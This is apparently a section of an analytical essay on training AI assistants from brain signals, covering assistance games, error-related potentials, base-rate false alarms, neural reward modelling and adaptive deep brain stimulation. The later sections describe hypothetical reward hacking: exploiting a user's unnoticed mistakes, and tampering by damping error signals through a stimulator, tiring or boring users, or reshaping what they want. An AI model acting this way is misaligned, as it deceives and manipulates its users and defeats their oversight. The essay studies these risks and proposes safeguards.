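Not knowing the goal gives the robot a reason to consult the human. Suppose an assistant could book a non-refundable trip, worth 10 to the user if they want to go and −20 if they don't, and it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they do. Booking at once has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the assistant asks first, it books only after a yes, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus perhaps 0.5 for the interruption. It therefore asks without needing a separate rule. This assistant would lose by removing its user's control, unlike the maximiser that niplav worried about, which would gain.

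The assistant becomes less cautious as it grows more certain. At 99 per cent certainty, booking at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.4, so the assistant books. This is convenient if it is right about the user, but if it has misread them, it stops asking just when they need to correct it. A brain link would supply far more evidence and so make the assistant certain sooner, which is an improvement only if it interprets the evidence correctly.

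The interpretation depends on P(action | θ), the assistant's model of how someone with a given goal behaves. Suppose an assistant suggests a meal delivery every Monday, and the user accepts five times in a row. If its model is that people accept 90 per cent of the suggestions they want and 30 per cent of those they don't, each acceptance triples the odds that the user wants the meals. Starting from even odds, the assistant reaches a probability of 99.6 per cent. But a tired user who finds typing hard might accept 80 per cent of the suggestions they don't want, and the same five acceptances would then justify a probability of only 64 per cent. Developers have to choose or train a model of the user, and behaviour alone can't show which model is right, because a keen user and a tired one may behave the same way.

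The original game also assumes that θ never changes and that the robot serves one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that serves several people who want different things. They point out that impossibility results from voting theory then apply and that people may have reason to mislead the robot about their preferences. A brain link might make it harder to mislead the robot, but it wouldn't determine whose wishes should prevail.

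Even with a good model of the user, finding the best way to help can take too much computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for the human and the assistant that approach about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible result. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about hard computational problems is false. This limit is for the worst case, and particular tasks may be easier. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled assistance games up to a Minecraft-like setting with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier work used simple grids and around ten goal parameters or fewer. Identifying one of those goals from scratch would take about 1,300 bits, or more than two minutes at 10 bits per second. An assistant can start sooner by doing the parts that most of the likely goals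 share.

An assistance game comes closer to answering the objection than any other design for a merged system, because the AI component has no goal except the user's. But engineers would still have to train an AI that really works this way and give it a sound model of the user. This is alignment work, and it doesn't require a brain link.

### Teaching a robot with error signals

People often react to a mistake before they say or do anything about it. The reaction shows up in EEG as an error-related potential, a brief change in voltage that is strongest over the front and middle of the scalp. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 studies of people working with robots and describes a dip about 80 milliseconds after a person's own error, then a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The response is involuntary.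 An earlier review, *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, reports that it also occurs when people watch a machine go wrong, and cites work in which people judged a robot arm purely by their own subjective criteria. The signal can reflect taste as well as fact, so it could tell an AI system something about what its user prefers.

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, showed how to turn the response into a reward, extending their own earlier work with simpler movements. Twelve healthy volunteers first watched about 350 movements of a device, a fifth of them wrong, while software learned to recognise their error signals. The volunteers then watched the device search for a target that only they knew. It began by moving at random. After each move,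 the software checked for an error signal and scored the move −1 if it found one and +1 if it did not. The device then updated its estimate of how good that move was:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (score + 0.4 × best next value − old value)

The best next value is the highest value of any move available from the new position. All values started at zero, so the value of the first move to score +1 rose to 0.1, and the value of a move that scored −1 fell to −0.1. The device increasingly chose the moves with the highest values.

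Although the detector was right only about 73 per cent of the time, the devices reached more than 12 targets on average in 100 moves, compared with about two for a device that kept moving at random. The method worked with a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. It works even with a poor detector because the mistakes average out. If the detector is right 74 per cent of the time about good and bad moves alike, a good move scores 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 on average and a bad one −0.48, so enough repetitions will separate them.

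Later studies have tried harder tasks. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. With only a reward for success and penalties for collisions, the arm never learned the task. Adding a reward based on error signals raised its success rate to 39 per cent by the end of training, while a detailed, hand-designed reward achieved 54 per cent. Accuracy in detecting the error signals was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, so the result shows that a robot can learn from noisy signals. But the researchers replayed signals from a public dataset of 12 people watching another robot, so nobody was reacting to the arm itself.

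A follow-up, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied how much the brain signal counted:

reward = task reward + w × (0.5 − p)

Here p is the estimated probability that the observer perceived an error, and w is the weight of the brain signal. The arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time without the brain signal, 37 per cent when w was 0.3, and 14 per cent when w was 0.5, the highest weight. At 0.5 it also had the fewest collisions, apparently because it had become too cautious to finish the task. The researchers chose 0.3 because it scored best on a measure of success that they had defined themselves.

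Detectors are also getting better. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, asked 12 people to watch an agent move through a maze and press a button whenever it took a wrong turn. Their best detector was right 82 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, and did worse when sounds or vibrations contradicted what people saw. These figures may overstate how well it detects errors. Every recording labelled as an error was centred on a button press and the others were not, so the software may have learned partly to detect the press.

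Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used infrared light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain, a method that tolerates movement better than EEG. They recorded 25 people watching or controlling agents in three simulated tasks, including a robot arm and a lunar lander. Their software scored 67 per cent at telling good performance from poor and 46 per cent at distinguishing three levels, on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. The signal lags by five to seven seconds, so an agent that acts ten times a second would take another 50 to 70 actions before the feedback arrived. The team has not yet trained an agent on these signals.

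### False alarms and unnoticed mistakes

In most of the experiments that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the researchers made the robot go wrong in 20 to 35 per cent of trials. A useful AI system would make far fewer mistakes, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of errors and also raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of correct actions. Over 1,000 actions, the results depend heavily on how often the AI errs:

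| AI's error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that mark real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. If 5 per cent of the assistant's actions were errors and it reversed its last action at every alarm, about five in six of those reversals would be wrong.

Such a detector can still be useful for routine behaviour. Errors set off alarms four times as often as correct actions do, so a system that repeats an action often enough can learn whether its user objects. It learns much less from a single alarm about a one-time decision, such as accepting an offer on a house.

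The table assumes that the user notices every error. An error the user misses produces no reaction for electrodes to pick up, however good the interface. With Iturrate's scoring and this detector, a correct action earns an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and an error the user notices earns −0.6. An error the user misses earns 0.6, the same as a correct action. If the user notices a certain kind of mistake one time in five, it earns 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.36 on average, so training still encourages it.

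Suppose the mistake is a shortcut, such as accepting a contract without checking the small print, and the system also earns 0.3 for saving time. The shortcut earns 0.66 and doing the job properly earns 0.6, so the system learns to take the shortcut. More data would not help, because the user's blind spots always push training in the same direction, whereas random detection mistakes cancel out.

Laboratory accuracy figures can hide this problem. In Liu's experiment, a wrong turn counted as an error only if the participant reported it, so the detector's score leaves out the ones people missed. Achanccaray and colleagues also found that heavy mental workload and boredom both weaken the error signal, and someone who supervises a reliable assistant all day will probably be bored for much of it.

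### Deciding which reactions count

In 2021 some alignment researchers suggested several uses for brain data other than error signals. Developers could train a model to imitate people's brain activity along with their words, in the hope that it would think more like a person. They could also record brain activity while people judged an AI system's answers, to learn how funny, disgusting or exciting each answer seemed as well as whether people approved. The most ambitious suggestion was to infer people's values from the recordings. It was also the vaguest, because it depended on knowing how the brain represents values.

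In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026), who works for a neurotechnology company, makes the general case for training AI on brain signals. Everything people write or do begins as brain activity, but much brain activity never shows in what they do. Ratings therefore capture only part of how people value things, and Donoso proposes using "reinforcement learning from human brain" at selected steps of a model's training to capture more of this. The theoretical proposal gives a good reason to expect extra information in the recordings, but someone still has to work out which of it expresses a person's values.

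A driving study shows why that is difficult. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 20 people in a driving simulator as the car in front braked suddenly. Unexpected events like this produce a peak in brain activity roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds later. The team trained software to predict from the view of the road whether a strong peak would follow, and its predictions were 82 per cent accurate. They then penalised a simulated self-driving car for getting into situations where the software predicted a strong peak. This car scored 79 out of 100 in the braking task, compared with 66 for a car trained on people's explicit comparisons of video clips and 16 for one trained without human feedback. Results varied widely between training runs.

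In traffic, avoiding surprises is a reasonable stand-in for driving safely. But the same peak also grows with mental effort, and any unusual event can produce it, even one unrelated to the task. A personal assistant trained with this reward might therefore try to keep its user from any mental effort or unusual event.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, tried to detect satisfaction more directly. Ten people viewed AI-generated images, and software used their EEG to predict, with 80.7 per cent accuracy, whether they were satisfied. When it detected dissatisfaction, the system rewrote the prompt and tried again, without changing the image model's weights. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65 to 92 per cent. The baseline was the first image, so some of the improvement may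 have come from having more attempts.

The team asked people to rate each image twice and left out the trials in which the two ratings disagreed. That makes sense for building a detector, but people are often unsure what they want in daily life, and an assistant that learned only from clear reactions would have little guidance at those times.

A user's reaction to an action can also change over time. Someone who is trying to save money may be delighted by an expensive purchase and regret it a month later. A reward based on the first few seconds of their reaction would teach the assistant to suggest more purchases. The assistant could wait for the regret, but by then it would have taken thousands of other actions and would have to work out which one the user regretted.

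*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, suggests inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural recordings. Developers could then build the desirable ones into AI systems and leave out drives such as aggression and power-seeking. This seems wise, since a faithful copy of human motivation would include those drives. But it means people have to choose which human drives an AI system should have, rather than copying whatever the recordings show.

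### Whether the learned goals carry over

Iturrate's team tested their method on targets that had played no part in training the detector, and it worked about as well. The detector could still recognise disapproval, but the device's own values went back to zero for each target, so it had to learn where to go from scratch. That is fine while a person watches every move, but an agent that works alone needs to have learned something that still applies when nobody is reacting.

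*Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to an assistance game. Fifty-seven people played a virtual-reality shooting game, and 46 of them returned for a second study, in which some played unaided and others had a live AI assistant. The assistant had to infer which spaceships the player was treating as enemies, then point them out. Its evidence was which ships the player shot and the player's EEG response when they first looked at each one. The assistant estimated how reliable each source was as it went along. It treated ships the player had not shot as unlabelled, because the player might not have got to them yet.

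When the enemies' appearance changed without warning, an assistant using EEG adapted 1.27 times faster than one using shots alone. So brain data can help a system follow a changing goal, which the original assistance game did not allow for. When the target stayed the same, EEG made little difference to whether the assistant found it. Live assistants succeeded in 99.4 per cent of rounds with EEG and 97.1 per cent without it.

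The goal in this game was a type of spaceship, and the researchers knew the right answer. A vision model with fixed weights already recognised the ships, so the assistant learned only a small set of numbers that stood in for a description of the target. Its algorithm could learn to give an unreliable signal less weight, but it could not learn that a signal pointed the wrong way. Assuming that signals never point the wrong way keeps the system stable in a game, but it would be risky with a person whose first reaction to medical advice is dislike, even when they need it.

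Zhuang and colleagues tested their cars in simulated towns that were new to the cars but had the same kinds of hazard as in training. They describe their brain-response predictor as specific to each scenario. Anthropic's near-copies of its blackmail test show that success on familiar cases can be misleading. Brain signals may be better training data than typed ratings, but developers would still need to test what a model does in situations its user has never reacted to.

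### A device that already follows a brain signal

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Conventional devices deliver the same stimulation all the time, while adaptive ones adjust it to the patient's brain activity. An adaptive device therefore both reads from the brain and writes to it, and its target is easy to state.

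Patients want to move well, but current deep brain stimulation devices target a proxy for how well they are moving. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* explains that the devices measure beta power, the strength of rhythms between 13 and 35 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. High beta power accompanies slowness and rigidity. In one common mode, the device increases stimulation when beta power rises above an upper threshold, reduces it when beta power falls below a lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

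The results are good for many patients but uneven. A review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, reports that the ADAPT-PD trial enrolled 68 people and excluded about a third from its analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signal was too weak. Adaptive stimulation did better than continuous stimulation in roughly 45 to 65 per cent of patients, depending on the mode, and 43 of the 68 chose to stay on it. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that the comparisons were unblinded, so patients' expectations may have affected the results. *Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment*, a double-blind study of seven people, found that adaptive stimulation improved walking compared with no stimulation and worked about as well as continuous stimulation.

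*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* describes how clinicians set the target for commercial devices in eight patients by choosing which brain signal each device would follow and what thresholds it would use. The patients' overall well-being improved, and six of them kept the adaptive mode. But artefacts in the recordings sometimes made a device adapt wrongly even though it was following its rule, which is based on measured beta power rather than the patient's movements.

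The patient and the doctor also have to decide which symptoms matter most. The think tank's proceedings describe a study in which stimulation at 60 pulses per second helped people whose feet tended to freeze as they walked, but did not improve their tremor or slowness. A patient may care about all of these, and the device's rule doesn't weigh them against one another.

### When the AI can change its own reward

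Adaptive stimulation changes the signal it responds to. Effective stimulation suppresses beta power, and the device then reduces stimulation as if the patient needed less help. In Parkinson's disease this is usually correct, because movement improves as beta power falls. The device also adjusts the strength of stimulation by a fixed rule and doesn't search for other ways to lower the reading.

A more capable AI component might find other ways to raise its reward. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 − p for each reply it drafts, where p is the probability that the user's brain registered an error. Its drafts displease the user 30 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.7. Better drafts could reduce this to 10 per cent and raise the average to 0.9. If the assistant also controlled a stimulator that could damp the error signal, it might cut the detected rate to 2 per cent and earn 0.98 without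 improving its drafts. Training would then favour using the stimulator over writing better drafts. Alignment researchers call this reward tampering.

A weaker form of this problem doesn't require write access. Since a heavy workload and boredom both reduce error signals, an assistant could score better by keeping its user busy or bored. It could do this without planning to, because training would strengthen whatever habits happened to precede fewer error signals, including ones that tired the user out.

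Engineers can block the direct route by using ordinary software to keep the stimulator out of the assistant's control, and by training the assistant only on recordings made while the stimulator is off. They could also check the brain signal against what the user says later, when rested. These precautions would make a merged system much safer, but each limits the close cooperation between the AI component and the brain that was the reason for merging.

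Assistance games suggest a different solution, in which the brain signal is only evidence about the user's goal and the payoff depends on the goal itself. An assistant would then have no reason to suppress the error signal, because doing so would destroy useful evidence without making the user better off. This works only if the assistant's model of the user includes the effect of stimulation on the signal. Otherwise, the assistant will treat a suppressed error signal as evidence that the user is content.

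The original game also fixes θ in advance, so it doesn't model an assistant that can change what its user wants. Persuasion can already do this to some extent, and write access to the brain might do it more directly. An assistant could then make its user want whatever was easiest to provide, and the user's brain signals would show no error.
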